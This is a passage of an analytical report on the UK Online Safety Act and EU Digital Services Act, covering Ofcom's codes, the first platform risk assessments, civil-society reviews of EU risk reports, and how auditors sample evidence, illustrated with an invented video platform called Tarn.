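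Smith's test allows a duty to be broad, so long as people can tell in advance what it covers. A law fails the test if its meaning becomes clear only when an official applies it, since that invites arbitrary decisions. Inforrm (2022), a media law blog, asked what makes a risk "material" or a harm "significant" in the draft UK Bill, and how many victims are an "appreciable" number. All three words remain in the Act's definition of non-designated content. The blog also quoted a lawyer's retort that "speech is not a tripping hazard", which is a fair criticism of the comparison with the loose floorboard.

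Defenders can answer that British employers have worked under the standard "so far as is reasonably practicable" for half a century. A firm that wants more certainty can follow a code, and the Act requires a code's measures to be clear and detailed enough for firms to understand what they involve. This answer is good enough for much of what the codes cover, such as blocking strangers' messages to children.

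The case for open-ended duties is weaker where a code itself relies on words like "appropriate". Smith found an example in Ofcom's 2025 proposals on proactive technology, meaning automated systems that look for illegal content before anyone complains. Ofcom wanted certain larger platforms to strike an "appropriate balance between precision and recall". Precision is the share of flagged material that is illegal, and recall is the share of illegal material that the system flags. Suppose users upload 1,000 illegal videos to Tarn in a week. A sensitive setting flags 3,000 videos, of which 900 are illegal, so it misses 100 illegal videos and wrongly flags 2,100 lawful ones. A stricter setting flags 700 videos, of which 600 are illegal, so it misses 400 illegal videos and wrongly flags 100 lawful ones.

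Ofcom listed factors for a firm to weigh but gave no figure for how many mistakes are acceptable. Two similar firms could therefore choose opposite settings and both comply. In *Ofcom's Proactive Technology Measures* (SCL, 2025), Smith notes that Ofcom accepted that the effect on free expression could vary significantly between services. Smith argues that a user then cannot predict whether a lawful post will stay up, and a court has no definite standard for judging whether the interference is proportionate.

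English judges do not demand complete certainty. Smith quotes Lord Sumption, a former Supreme Court justice, who held that a law need not settle every question in advance if people can apply its principles predictably. Smith also concedes that the regulator is "caught between a rock and a hard place", and no single error rate would suit both fraud and child grooming. But Ofcom could have set a different maximum for each, or a range, and still left firms free to choose their software.

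### Lawful speech

Tarn earns almost nothing from any one video about recovering from an eating disorder. If it leaves up content that Ofcom later decides it should have dealt with, it risks an investigation and, in a serious enough case, a fine of up to £50 million. So when its moderators are unsure about a video, it is cheaper for Tarn to hide it.

*The Bypass Strategy* (2024) describes a more systematic version of this. Deciding whether a post is a crime can mean judging the poster's intentions and possible defences, which no firm can do millions of times a day. The article argues that the Act encourages platforms to write and enforce house rules broader than the criminal law, so that they never have to decide whether a post is illegal. A user whose post was lawful then has little to complain about, because the post did break the house rules.

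After the children's duties took effect on 25 July 2025, platforms restricted some lawful material. Irandoost and Parry, in *Unintended consequences of the Online Safety Act for lawful participation*, collect cases that BBC Verify found. X restricted a video of a man searching rubble in Gaza for his family, although it showed no bodies, and lifted the restriction after the BBC got in touch. X also restricted footage of a speech in Parliament about grooming gangs that anyone could watch on Parliament's website. Reddit asked for age checks on some discussions of the wars in Ukraine and Gaza.

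The AVP Association, which represents companies that sell age checks and so has a commercial interest in the question, replies that the Act does not require anyone to remove legal content for adults. It suggests that platforms misread the law, used filters that were too broad, and overlooked their duty to protect free expression. The association may well be right about the text, but if companies with large legal departments misread it, that supports Smith's argument.

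The vagueness of the general duty is only part of the explanation, though. Age checks are among the Act's more specific demands. Smith's test concerns uncertainty about which content counts as harmful, and a narrow rule can create just as much of it. An order to delete every harmful diet video within 24 hours, backed by the same fine, would push Tarn's moderators in the same direction, perhaps harder.

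Woods (2019) responded by moving the duty away from individual posts. *The Statutory Duty of Care and Fundamental Freedoms* examined how a firm's design and business choices, from the tools for creating content to the handling of complaints, could be tested against human rights. This is a persuasive defence of the original proposal, but it covers less of the Act that Parliament eventually passed, which includes age checks and takedown duties.

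Americans have had the same argument over the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn first introduced in 2022. It would require platforms to take reasonable care in designing their features to prevent or reduce listed harms to minors, including eating disorders and depression. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation opposed it. They feared that a platform unable to tell which posts might make a teenager depressed would hide whole subjects, such as sexuality or abortion, and that politicians would use the duty against speech they disliked.

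The sponsors replied that the duty covered design and did not stop a minor from searching for anything. In early 2024 they also removed state attorneys general, many of them elected partisans, from enforcing the duty and left enforcement to the Federal Trade Commission. The Senate passed a package containing the bill by 91 votes to 3 that July. The House did not vote on it before that Congress ended, and the sponsors reintroduced the bill in 2025.

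Much of the disagreement is about whether a feature would still be harmful if it carried different material. Videos that start automatically can keep a child awake whatever they show, and a duty to address that hardly restricts speech. A run of forty diet videos, however, does harm because the videos are about dieting. For harms like this, opponents are right that a design duty also regulates content, but the judgement about content can be fairly crude, and spacing the videos out restricts speakers much less than removing them.

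### Small services

The Act applies to a far larger and more varied group than the big social networks politicians mostly talk about. The government estimated that it would cover about 25,000 providers in the UK, 80% of them with fewer than ten employees (quoted in Smith, 2026, *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*). Many are volunteer-run forums. In *The Pocket Online Safety Bill*, Smith (2023) objected to the assumption behind this broad scope, that simply giving people somewhere to speak in public creates a risk and so justifies a duty of care.

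An open-ended duty is hardest on volunteers who run small forums. They have no compliance staff and cannot pay for legal advice on what "proportionate" means, but they still face the £18 million maximum fine. Some would rather close their forums than take that risk. The Hamster Forum, a discussion board for hamster owners, closed in 2025, and its operators blamed the Online Safety Act.

Ofcom can reply that it expects much less of a small, low-risk service, and that a fine near the maximum for a hamster forum would be absurd. Both points are true, but the volunteer who runs the forum still has to assess the risks, write the assessment, interpret proportionality along with the other standards, and trust the regulator to be sensible.

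Kaplow's comparison favours a rule here, because thousands of small hobby forums closely resemble one another and face the same few questions, so one precise answer would fit most of them. Woods and Perrin dropped their size threshold partly because small sites can be dangerous too, but Parliament could exempt small forums that lack the riskier features, such as private messages and image uploads. That exemption would be much easier to apply than a duty to be proportionate, and it would miss fewer dangerous sites than a threshold based only on size.

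### Who makes the law

If the statute leaves the details open, the regulator fills them in, which Smith thinks makes matters worse. In the 2019 article he wrote that "the regulator is not an alchemist". A regulator can turn a vague duty into something that looks like rules, but it has still made the policy itself. He asked why it is acceptable for Parliament to hand basic policy choices to Ofcom if it is wrong to hand them to a policeman or a judge.

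One answer to the charge of vagueness is that Ofcom's codes are subject to checks that a police officer applying a vague offence in the street does not face. Ofcom must consult on the codes, and Parliament keeps some control because a minister lays them before it and either House can reject them. On 16 November 2026 the online safety minister laid amendments to four codes and a new code on proactive technologies (Murray, 2026, *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*). A firm may also depart from a code, but not from an ordinary law.

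These safeguards take time. In written evidence that Smith quotes, Ofcom attributed its pace to its duties to consult, gather robust evidence, respect human rights law and hear firms' objections. It was already consulting on the proactive technology measures by August 2025, and the code reached Parliament fifteen months later. That is faster than the five years an average factory regulation once took, but Tarn may have changed its ranking model several times in those fifteen months. Woods and Perrin wanted a general duty largely to avoid this delay, but most of it returns if firms need a code before they can know what the duty means.

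### When the code becomes the duty

Campaigners for children make nearly the opposite complaint, that the codes have made an ambitious duty narrow and cautious. In February 2025 a joint briefing by children's groups, 5Rights Foundation's *Implementation of the Online Safety Act* (2025), argued that Ofcom's codes would leave children exposed to harm and should require services to be safe by design. That month a speaker in a Commons debate, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Online Safety Act* (2025), said that the safe harbour gives a service little reason to deal with a risk that the code leaves out.

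Coglianese and Lazer had warned of a similar problem even where guidance gives no legal protection. US food regulators publish detailed advice on safety plans and let firms use other methods if they show scientifically that those methods work. Following the advice is cheaper than proving an alternative, so in practice firms may treat it as binding. The UK safe harbour adds a legal incentive to follow the codes. Suppose Tarn's engineers think that breaking up runs of diet videos would help, but no code mentions it. The change would reduce viewing time without reducing Tarn's risk of a fine. A manager who approved it would be acting out of conscience or fear of bad publicity.

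In Kaplow's terms, the code has turned the standard back into a set of rules. The rules are easy to apply, which suits smaller firms, but they go out of date and leave some risks uncovered. Children's groups would therefore welcome a code from Ofcom that only required services to be "safe by design", while free-expression lawyers would find it hopelessly vague. Requiring large platforms to act on every serious risk in their own assessments, whether or not a code mentions it, would address much of the children's groups' complaint. It would also give those platforms a stronger reason to understate risks in their assessments.

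### The dispute over Ofcom's powers

On 3 November 2026, some of the people who had shaped the Act gave the House of Lords their assessment of it, published in the Communications and Digital Committee's *The Online Safety Act* (2026). Ofcom had just reported no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the children's duties began.

Sir Jeremy Wright, who as Culture Secretary produced the White Paper, still preferred a duty of care to a list of dos and don'ts that would soon be out of date. He suggested that a lack of progress might not mean failure, because the harms keep multiplying. That is possible, but the same argument could excuse almost any result. His stronger point was that the Act allows Ofcom to do more than it is prepared to do.

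Woods agreed that the approach was right, and warned that replacing it now would give firms a reason to stop complying with the current law. She also admitted that she had assumed the regulator would go further without explicit direction from Parliament, and that this had "perhaps proved unfounded". The codes concentrate on takedown systems and age checks, which the Act specifically mentions. "Maybe the regulator was at sea", she said. Woods was describing a regulator that read an open duty cautiously and relied on the parts that looked like rules, whereas critics usually worry that a vague duty gives officials too much power.

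Damian Collins, who chaired the parliamentary committee that examined the draft Bill, accused Ofcom of misreading the Act. According to Collins, Ofcom said in written evidence that platforms have no proactive obligation to scan for illegal content. He had always expected platforms to look for it without waiting for complaints, and he pointed to the Act's duty to prevent access to such content.

The Act's wording supports Collins. It requires proportionate measures to prevent users from encountering the priority kinds of illegal content at all, and a platform that acts only on complaints does not protect the first person who sees an illegal video. But automatically scanning what people post is a serious intrusion, and "proportionate measures" is a weak basis for requiring it of every platform. Other lawmakers settled the question expressly. The EU prohibits general obligations to monitor users,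 and Collins noted that Canada's bill rules out a duty to scan proactively. Ofcom's codes recommend scanning for certain material, so the remaining disagreement seems to be about what a firm must do where no code recommends scanning.

Ofcom's leaders describe the codes as a necessary first stage. Its chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, told MPs in October 2026 that without a code "you cannot measure the response against it", and so cannot get to enforcement (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *The work of Ofcom*, 2026). He said Ofcom had spent a year and a half writing codes and was now moving on to changing what firms do. In *Online Safety Act* (2026), a letter to the Lords committee, Ofcom's group director for online safety, Griffiths, suggested making it easier to obtain court orders that restrict a site's business in the UK, and adding a power to order urgent interim action. Those powers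 would help against sites that defy the regulator, but they would not settle what a cooperative firm like Tarn owes its users beyond the codes.

Cheshire's argument is fair to firms, which should know the standard before they are judged against it, but it leaves the general duty with little force of its own. British workplace law avoids this partly by shifting the burden of proof. Once prosecutors show that an employer exposed people to a risk, the employer must prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. The Online Safety Act copied the broad duty but not this rule. Ofcom must therefore show that a firm's measures fell short, even though the firm understands its product far better, so Ofcom unsurprisingly prefers cases where a code already specifies what is required.

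In June 2026 the government turned to a blunter rule, announcing plans to ban under-16s from social media and restrict some high-risk features. Ofcom responded with an open letter reminding firms that their existing duties still applied (Griffiths, 2026, *Safety duties remain in force and Ofcom expects full compliance*). Even a ban leaves room for vagueness, because somebody has to define social media. According to Smith, a minister told MPs in November that the ban would cover platforms that have an algorithm, let users post material and exist to enable online interaction, and the Culture Secretary has suggested that it might extend to online marketplaces where buyers and sellers can message each other.

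## What Ofcom found in the first UK risk assessments

Most UK firms don't have to publish their risk assessments, so nearly everything outsiders know about the first ones comes from Ofcom. Its *Online Safety Risk Assessments* (December 2025) reviewed 104 of these assessments and reported "notable issues" in how firms had assessed risks and kept records.

Ofcom could see from the documents whether a firm had covered every kind of harm and whether the reasons supported the ratings, but it could not tell from them alone whether users were any safer. A firm's records can make its feed look safer or more dangerous than it is.

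### How Ofcom obtained the records

Ofcom used its legal powers to demand illegal content risk assessments from selected services under its *Enforcement Programme to monitor compliance with the illegal content risk assessment duties* (2025), which began on 3 March 2025. It wanted to check compliance, see how firms were applying the guidance and encourage good practice. The records were due by 31 March. Ofcom reported that a few firms got extensions and that three neither sent anything nor asked for more time. It requested children's risk assessments that summer, after the 24 July deadline for completing them.

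This produced 72 illegal content assessments and 32 children's assessments, according to Nicole Nolan of Ofcom, whose talk to compliance staff is covered in Resolver's *What Ofcom’s Year 1 Reviews Reveal About Year 2 OSA Risk Assessments*. The assessments totalled more than 10,000 pages, an average of nearly 100 pages each.

The law firm Wiggin judged in *What can we learn* that most of the records came from the largest or riskiest services in their sectors. They therefore provide little evidence of how small services, such as a fishing forum run by a volunteer, coped. Large firms have compliance departments and knew that Ofcom would read their work, so their records ought to be among the better ones.

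Katten's *New Year New Risk Assessment*, another law firm's summary, reports that almost all providers sent their records on time, most identified the risk factors Ofcom expected, and many records were of high quality. But Ofcom asked eleven providers to revisit their assessments and five to reconsider their risk levels.

### The five areas for improvement

Ofcom sorted the weaknesses into five areas. Tarn's entries below are invented, but the faults in the weak ones are faults that Ofcom reported.

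Ofcom wants a separate rating for each kind of priority illegal content (there were then 17) and each kind of content harmful to children. Many firms organised their records around their own terms of service instead, and some grouped several harms together. Tarn might write, "Dangerous behaviour: low risk. Our community guidelines prohibit it." A reader couldn't tell from this whether Tarn had considered eating disorders. A better record would rate suicide, self-injury and eating disorder content separately, and might rate only eating disorder content as high, because of the diet videos.

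Firms had some excuse for grouping, since Resolver points out that Ofcom's own risk profiles for children put suicide and self-harm content in a single entry. Firms also relied on their house rules, and Katten reports that many lacked evidence on harms those rules did not explicitly cover, such as coercive behaviour, foreign interference and the proceeds of crime. If Tarn's moderators have no category for coercive behaviour, they will record no cases of it, and whoever writes the assessment may conclude that it isn't happening.

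**Analysing the product.** Most firms listed the right risk factors, but few used them to work out how their own design made harm more likely. In a weak entry, Tarn would say that it has a recommender system, that Ofcom links such systems to self-harm content, and that the risk is low. In a better one, it would explain that its feed ranks videos by expected viewing time, report what the feed showed test accounts registered as fourteen-year-olds after they lingered on a self-harm video, and describe what it did to stop the feed showing similar videos in a row.

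Ofcom also objected to firms that relied on the ages users gave at sign-up. Unless Tarn has highly effective age checks, it should assume that some of its users are under 13, even if its terms don't allow them.

**Showing that controls work.** Firms described their moderation at length but seldom showed how well it worked. Slaughter and May's *Lessons in online safety* singles out content moderation and changes to recommender systems as areas where explanations were weak. If Tarn writes "We use automated detection and trained moderators", Ofcom learns which controls Tarn has but not how much harmful content they catch. Suppose Tarn instead wrote that staff had checked 20,000 randomly chosen videos and found 80 that encouraged self-injury, of which its software had flagged 60. Ofcom would then know that the software misses about a quarter of such videos, and could ask for the same figure next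 year.

**Using relevant evidence.** Some firms treated a lack of detected harm as proof of low risk. Tarn, for example, might rate the risk of foreign interference as negligible because it found none last year. If nobody had looked for networks of fake accounts, Tarn would do better to say so and rate the risk higher until somebody had. Firms also made too little use of user complaints. Larger firms seldom mentioned independent experts, which surprised Ofcom because some of them have said publicly that they consult experts.

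Ofcom praised one video games company for rating its risk of illegal hate speech as high even though it had moderators and gave users their own controls. According to Wiggin, the company based the rating on the size of its service and on users' reports about voice chat.

In 69 of the 104 records, the firm named nobody as responsible for the assessment. This matches Nolan's figures, which show that 29% of the illegal content records (21) and 44% of the children's records (14) named someone. Only 56% of the illegal content records showed that the findings had gone through proper internal reporting, compared with 69% of the children's records.

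An entry that named the executive responsible, the date of approval and the senior committee that saw the results would be better than "Approved by the Trust and Safety team". One large provider that Ofcom commended sent its executives monthly reports and briefed its board at least once a year. Many records did not explain how the firm would keep the assessment current or assess new features.

The missing names are probably the least serious of these faults, though they got a lot of attention. Tarn could add a name in a minute without learning anything about its feed, but measuring what its software misses would take some work. Still, Ofcom plainly asks for the name in its guidance, and it is odd that two-thirds of these long documents lack it.

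### Suicide and self-harm ratings

The Molly Rose Foundation is a suicide prevention charity named after Molly Russell, who died in 2017 aged 14 after seeing large amounts of suicide and self-harm material online. In December 2025 it accused platforms of systematically playing down their risks. Its *Systematic failures in Online Safety Act risk assessments* (2025) highlighted the ratings in Ofcom's report. No platform rated itself high risk for content about suicide, self-harm, depression or eating disorders, and the vast majority rated themselves low risk for suicide and self-harm. One major platform rated itself low risk for every harm it analysed.

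These ratings come from the children's assessments. Encouraging or assisting suicide is also a crime, and firms rate that risk separately in their illegal content assessments, where only one service rated it as high. The Foundation counts 69 illegal content assessments and 34 children's assessments. These figures differ slightly from Nolan's, but the difference hardly affects the Foundation's point.

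The Foundation called the ratings "simply not credible", citing research in which more than a third of teenagers had seen such material within a week. But ratings take existing controls into account, so a service that catches nearly all of its dangerous material could honestly rate its risk as low, and some services in the group may carry very little of it. A firm that relies on its controls to justify a low rating still needs evidence that they work, and that evidence was limited in most of the records. Ofcom's findings show that many firms had not justified their ratings, but do not prove that the ratings were wrong.

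The low ratings matter more than the absence of high ones, because many of the measures in Ofcom's codes apply from medium risk upwards. A platform gains little by moving from high to medium but can drop some measures by moving from medium to low. Low ratings with little evidence behind them therefore deserve the most scepticism.

The Foundation was almost as critical of Ofcom. Because Ofcom had asked only five platforms to reconsider their ratings, the Foundation thought it had "tacitly endorsed" most of the others. The Foundation wanted early, public enforcement instead of private discussions. Its criticism infers a lot from Ofcom's silence, because Ofcom had also promised individual feedback to every service it supervises. But that feedback is private, so outsiders can't tell whether Ofcom challenged a low rating for self-harm.

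### Snapchat's revised assessment

Ofcom (2026) defended its approach a month later, in a January statement. It said that it had told eleven platforms of "serious concerns" and that all of them had sent revised assessments or more information. It gave details of only one platform, Snapchat.

Snapchat's owner, Snap, had not clearly rated the risk of every kind of priority illegal content, and Ofcom thought some of its ratings were probably too low. Snap revised its assessment, but Ofcom was still not satisfied. Officials then said they were considering enforcement, and Snap's senior managers promised a full review. Ofcom put the company into what it calls compliance remediation, a last chance to fix the problems before a formal investigation. On 1 December 2025, eight months after the original deadline, Snap submitted an assessment in which it had reconsidered the risk level for every harm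 it had identified.

Snapchat may also be the platform that rated itself low risk for everything. The Foundation's briefing does not name that platform but says Ofcom was discussing compliance remediation with it, and Snapchat was the only one of the eleven to go through that process.

Suzanne Cater, Ofcom's director of enforcement, said the new ratings would mean Snapchat had to put all the necessary measures in place. Ofcom's *Snap Inc's compliance assurances to address concerns* (2026) is more cautious. It describes "significant and meaningful change" in the assessment but says that closing the case is not a decision on whether the new version complies with the Act.

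The case supports both sides of the argument. Ofcom got a large company to rewrite its assessment without a fine or a court case, and the higher ratings should mean that more of the codes' measures apply. But polite criticism failed the first time, and Snap revised its assessment thoroughly only once it faced enforcement, which favours the Foundation's view that firms respond to a credible threat.

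A higher risk rating does not protect users until the company changes its product. Snap has agreed to adopt all of Ofcom's recommended anti-grooming measures, including blocking contact from adult strangers by default, according to SCL's *Tech firms commit to stronger anti-grooming measures in response to Ofcom demands*. Those changes would be much better evidence of progress than the revised risk assessment, especially since Ofcom has found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content.

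### Meta and assessments written by AI

While firms were still preparing their first children's assessments, the American broadcaster NPR reported that Meta planned to use AI to produce up to 90% of its risk assessments. In a joint letter of 6 June, the Molly Rose Foundation (2025) and 23 other organisations and experts asked Ofcom to say that it would not normally consider an automated assessment suitable and sufficient. They feared a "box-ticking process churned out by untested and unproven AI". One signatory, Arturo Béjar, had worked on user safety at Meta.

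Meta denied using AI to make decisions about risk (Figueiredo, 2025, *Meta denies using AI in risk decisions*). In the same article, Ofcom said it was reviewing the concerns and that the staff who completed, reviewed and approved an assessment must sign it. According to the Molly Rose Foundation, Ofcom later said it was relaxed about Meta using generative AI as long as the result met the legal standard.

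There is a reasonable case for judging an assessment by its result and not its method, since software could read a million complaints that no team would get through, and a person can write an empty assessment unaided. But a language model could fix several of the faults Ofcom found in 2025 on paper without anyone at the firm learning more about its risks. It could easily give every harm its own heading and write a plausible paragraph about how the recommender system affects each one. As such text becomes easier to produce, Ofcom can infer less from good prose about whether anyone has thought about the product, and the measurements behind it matter more. The signatures offer limited reassurance when two-thirds of the first records did not name a responsible person.

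In September 2025, the Molly Rose Foundation (2025) asked Ofcom to investigate whether Meta's assessments had missed the risks its chatbots posed to children. For several weeks after the July deadline, Meta had kept chatbot policies that it later called an error. The Foundation argued that a suitable and sufficient assessment would have caught risks that Meta was now "rushing to close". This is a fair test that an outsider can apply without reading the assessment, but it cannot establish that Meta missed the risk. Meta might have identified the risk and underrated it, or identified it correctly and done nothing.

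### The second round

On 1 April 2026 Ofcom sent 30 providers legally binding demands for risk assessments covering 43 services. More than 70 assessments were due by 31 July, according to Ofcom's *Pressing platforms to prioritise safety by design* (2026). Ofcom had already told firms to correct the faults its report identified, name the person responsible and expect enforcement if they did not improve. In its December bulletin (Ofcom, 2025), it also said it planned to check whether firms assessed risks before making significant changes, such as adding AI features.

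Ofcom does not appear to have published any findings from this round yet. When it does, the more informative figures would be how many services moved from low risk to medium or high, and how many could say what share of harmful material their controls miss. A rise in the number of named individuals will mean little.

Ofcom has meanwhile opened formal investigations into assessments by two of the largest companies. *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (Ofcom, 2026), which began in January and was still open in October, covers X's illegal content and children's assessments as well as its safety measures. On 6 October Ofcom opened its first investigation into Meta under the Act, which concerns Instants, a disappearing-content feature that Instagram launched in May. *Ofcom opens first investigation into Meta under Online Safety Act* (Fox, 2026) reports that Ofcom wants to know whether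 Meta adequately assessed the risks before the launch.

Meta replied that Instants blocks screenshots, resharing and forwarding, and that it had briefed Ofcom before the launch, according to Free Press Journal's *Meta's Instagram Instant Feature Under Investigation For Risk Checks* (2026). Those safeguards may be good, but a firm can add safeguards without assessing what else could go wrong. The briefing is more awkward for Ofcom because, by Meta's account, it knew about the feature before the launch and opened its investigation five months later.

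## What outsiders found in the EU reports and audits

EU risk assessments and audit reports are public, apart from redactions, whereas most UK risk assessments are not. Nineteen platforms and search engines published their first set in November 2024 and their second a year later. Companies were still publishing the third set in early December 2026. Some companies had already written two assessments by the first publication date, so studies count either two or three rounds by the end of 2025.

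In August 2026 the European Union expanded the list of services that must write risk assessments, adding Reddit and Roblox as platforms and ChatGPT as a search engine, so OpenAI will have to write one too.

Campaigners and academics have done most of the close reading of the EU reports and audits. They found long descriptions of policies and teams, but little evidence about whether these protect anyone.

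### Bad actors and product design

EU law requires companies to consider risks from both misuse and design. If Tarn were assessing the risk its app poses to elections, misuse would include fake accounts that spread the wrong polling date. Design would include whether its feed favours the angriest politicians because angry viewers keep watching, which could happen without any fake accounts. Design is the more awkward subject because the company chose it and earns money from it.

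*Civic Discourse and Electoral Processes in the Risk Assessment and Mitigation Measures* (Reich and Calabrese, 2025) examines how the first published reports on Facebook, Instagram, Google Search, YouTube, TikTok and X covered risks to civic discourse and elections. Reich and Calabrese wrote it for two campaigning networks, the Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties) and the European Partnership for Democracy. They judged the reports against the networks' own list of risks to civic debate, which includes unlabelled political adverts, wrongful removal of political posts and the role of influencers. They found that most companies concentrated on disinformation around elections.

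Meta divided Facebook's risks into 19 problem areas and 122 risks, yet wrote little about how ranking amplifies some posts over others. Its assessment of Instagram was nearly identical, although Instagram's users are younger and creators and celebrities have more influence there. Reich and Calabrese thought Meta was reluctant to go beyond box-ticking. They found X's assessment clearer and liked its attempt to cite research, but X played down its influence on elections by arguing that causation is hard to establish.

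The Knight-Georgetown Institute's brief *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* covers the first round of risk assessments for all 19 services. The institute found that companies mostly had not considered their own design or supported their claims with data. Snap wrote seven pages on physical and mental well-being, mostly about harmful content, but did not consider how Quick Add, which can recommend adults to minors, might lead to unwanted contact.

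TikTok's assessment highlighted a tool for setting a daily limit on screen time, but neither TikTok nor its auditor considered whether the tool worked. The brief cites documents from American lawsuits showing that TikTok's own staff expected such tools to do little about harmful use by minors. YouTube did better by considering how its features might encourage addictive habits in children, although it did not say whether its own time limits helped.

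### Ratings and the evidence behind them

Companies also score their risks in ways that are hard to compare. Watolla (2026), in *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures*, found that Snapchat rated severity on three levels, Pinterest on four, and LinkedIn, Meta, TikTok and X on five, while Google gave no scale. X and Facebook also number their tiers in opposite directions. Tier 1 at X covers the most serious remaining risks and tier 2 covers medium ones, while a higher tier at Facebook means a higher risk.

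Before controls, Facebook put child sexual abuse material in tier 5, hate speech in tier 4 and breaches of intellectual property in tier 2. After controls, it put all three in tier 2. Moving child sexual abuse material from tier 5 to tier 2 implies that the controls work very well, but Reich and Calabrese found little information on how Meta had tested them.

The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil society organisation in The Hague, reviewed the 2023, 2024 and 2025 risk assessments of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments* (March 2026). It looked only at fundamental rights and judged the companies against recommendations it had written with another campaign group, Access Now. Each assessment ran to more than 100 pages, but none covered the full range of rights in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights.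 TikTok gave fundamental rights a single rating of "medium" and named the five most relevant rights, without explaining how likely or severe the effect on each would be.

ECNL also compared the assessments with figures the companies had published elsewhere. In the first half of 2025, YouTube users made 483,750 complaints about moderation decisions, and YouTube reversed 247,357 of them, or 51%. TikTok restored about 1.3 million items after just over 3 million complaints, while reporting that its automated moderation was more than 98% accurate. Neither company discussed these reversals properly in its risk assessment.

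The two TikTok figures may both be right, even though they look contradictory. Suppose Tarn removes a million videos, 980,000 of them correctly. All 20,000 people whose videos were wrongly removed complain, and so do 25,000 whose videos were correctly removed. If Tarn reverses only the wrong removals, it reverses 20,000 of the 45,000 decisions people complained about, or 44%, even though 98% of its removals were correct. ECNL is still right that a risk assessment should explain such figures, since a reader worried about free expression will want to know whose videos were wrongly removed and how long they stayed down.

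X made a weaker argument from its own appeals data. It reported that users appealed about 2% of the posts it had labelled for restricted reach and that it reversed its decision in 1% of those appeals, which it said suggested roughly 99% accuracy. For every 100,000 labelled posts, that makes about 2,000 appeals and 20 reversals. These figures provide almost no evidence about the 98,000 labels that nobody appealed, or about posts that should have been labelled but were not.

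Better measurement is possible. *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) examined how companies and auditors in the first round chose samples to check. Snapchat's staff use a daily random sample to estimate what share of content breaks the rules, with a margin of error of 5%. YouTube has people review random samples to estimate how much its automated systems miss, but it did not give the sample size. Sekwenz and colleagues could not tell how the company had sampled for ten of the fifteen services or groups of services they compared.

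### Whether the reports improved

The reports have become easier to read. In the first round, most of the five platforms that ECNL studied had no separate section on fundamental rights. By the third, all except YouTube had one, but ECNL found no meaningful improvement in the substance of the reports.

Liberties and the European Partnership for Democracy reached a similar conclusion in *From First to Second Iteration* (2026), which reviews the reports published in November 2025 for the same six services as before, plus LinkedIn. The review applies four tests: whether a company examined its own design, how broadly it understood civic debate, whether outsiders could check that its mitigations worked, and how open it was about its staff and consultations. It uses five grades, from "very weak" to "very strong".

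Facebook and Instagram shared one set of grades, as did Google's two services, so the review contains 20 grades. Twelve were "weak", seven were "limited" and none were "strong". The remaining grade, a "very weak", went to Meta for how far outsiders could check its mitigations. LinkedIn gets credit in the review for asking whether its own design might worsen harm, though it largely concluded that its professional character keeps the risk low.

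The two networks did not grade the earlier reports on this scale, so their finding that nothing substantial had changed depends on their overall judgement. They could have missed a modest improvement from "very weak" to "weak". But ECNL found much the same on a different subject, which makes the conclusion more believable.

The 2026 reports contain more signs of change. Scott and Jahangir (2026) built a searchable library of the reports for the news site Tech Policy Press. Their article, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, examines recurring themes, including four topics across 12 services. Most companies now compare their child protection measures with the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines. Snapchat added the risks of under-13s getting onto the app and criminals recruiting children there. Google added the risks of people using AI when thinking about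 suicide and forming unhealthy relationships with chatbots.

These substantive changes suggest that companies respond when the regulator states clearly what it expects, but they do not show that companies assessed the new risks well. X, under investigation over sexual images that its Grok chatbot produced, acknowledged that AI makes such images cheaper to create but treated them mostly as something people make elsewhere. TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated over a year, but it was unclear how many AI-generated videos its users had posted in total.

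Scott and Jahangir wrote before some of the 2026 documents had appeared. Their search tool matches exact words, so it can miss a company that describes the same risk in different words. The tool is more useful for finding which subjects companies mention than for assessing what they wrote about them.

### The limits of reading from outside

An outside reader can show that a report leaves something out, but it is much harder to show that the company never did the work. ECNL says that X published no criteria for its tiers, and anyone can check this in the report. However, X may have criteria in an internal manual, or may have removed them as confidential.

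Redaction probably explains only some of the gaps, because Reich and Calabrese understood that the public versions were very close to what the companies had sent the Commission. If so, the Commission had to ask for much of the missing evidence separately, which defeats part of the reports' purpose.

The standards used in these reviews also call for some caution, because campaign groups wrote them and they sometimes go beyond what the law clearly requires. ECNL, for example, wants companies to list every right they may affect and rate the severity and likelihood of each effect. That would be useful, but the Act does not prescribe this format. The groups are also civil society organisations themselves, so they have an interest in their complaint that companies consult too few such organisations. They share earlier work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number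 of fully independent studies. The academic work on sampling by Sekwenz and colleagues is useful corroboration, because it addressed a technical question and also found that many companies hadn't explained their methods.

Like Ofcom, these readers could not tell from the documents alone whether users were any safer. The auditors were better placed to judge, because the law gives them access to a company's data, premises and staff.

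### How an auditor reaches an opinion

Each platform chooses and pays its own auditor. Albert reports in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. The other two were FTI Consulting's audit of X and Holistic AI's audit of Wikipedia.

For each duty, the auditor is supposed to decide what compliance means, gather evidence and give an opinion. The first audits followed an international standard that grew out of financial auditing (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond the Checkbox*). Auditors inspect documents and samples of code, interview managers, ask third parties for confirmation, watch staff carry out procedures, and repeat some themselves.

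These methods suit a duty such as sending a receipt to everyone who reports illegal content. An auditor can take some reports and check whether each one produced a receipt. According to Sekwenz and colleagues, EY typically checked 25 items when there were more than 250 to choose from, and at least 15 more if it found a problem. Suppose Tarn's system fails to send a receipt 5% of the time. The chance that a random sample of 25 contains no failures is

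(1 − 0.05)^25 ≈ 0.28

So EY would miss the fault more than a quarter of the time. If all 25 items pass, the auditor can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 11%. A sample of 25 may be enough for checking receipts, but it would be a poor way to look for rare and serious failures, such as a missed report of child abuse.

The method works less well for Tarn's feed. EY checks whether each item in its samples has the required attribute, but no attribute of a single item can show that forty diet videos in a row are too many for a particular fourteen-year-old.

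### What the first audits left out

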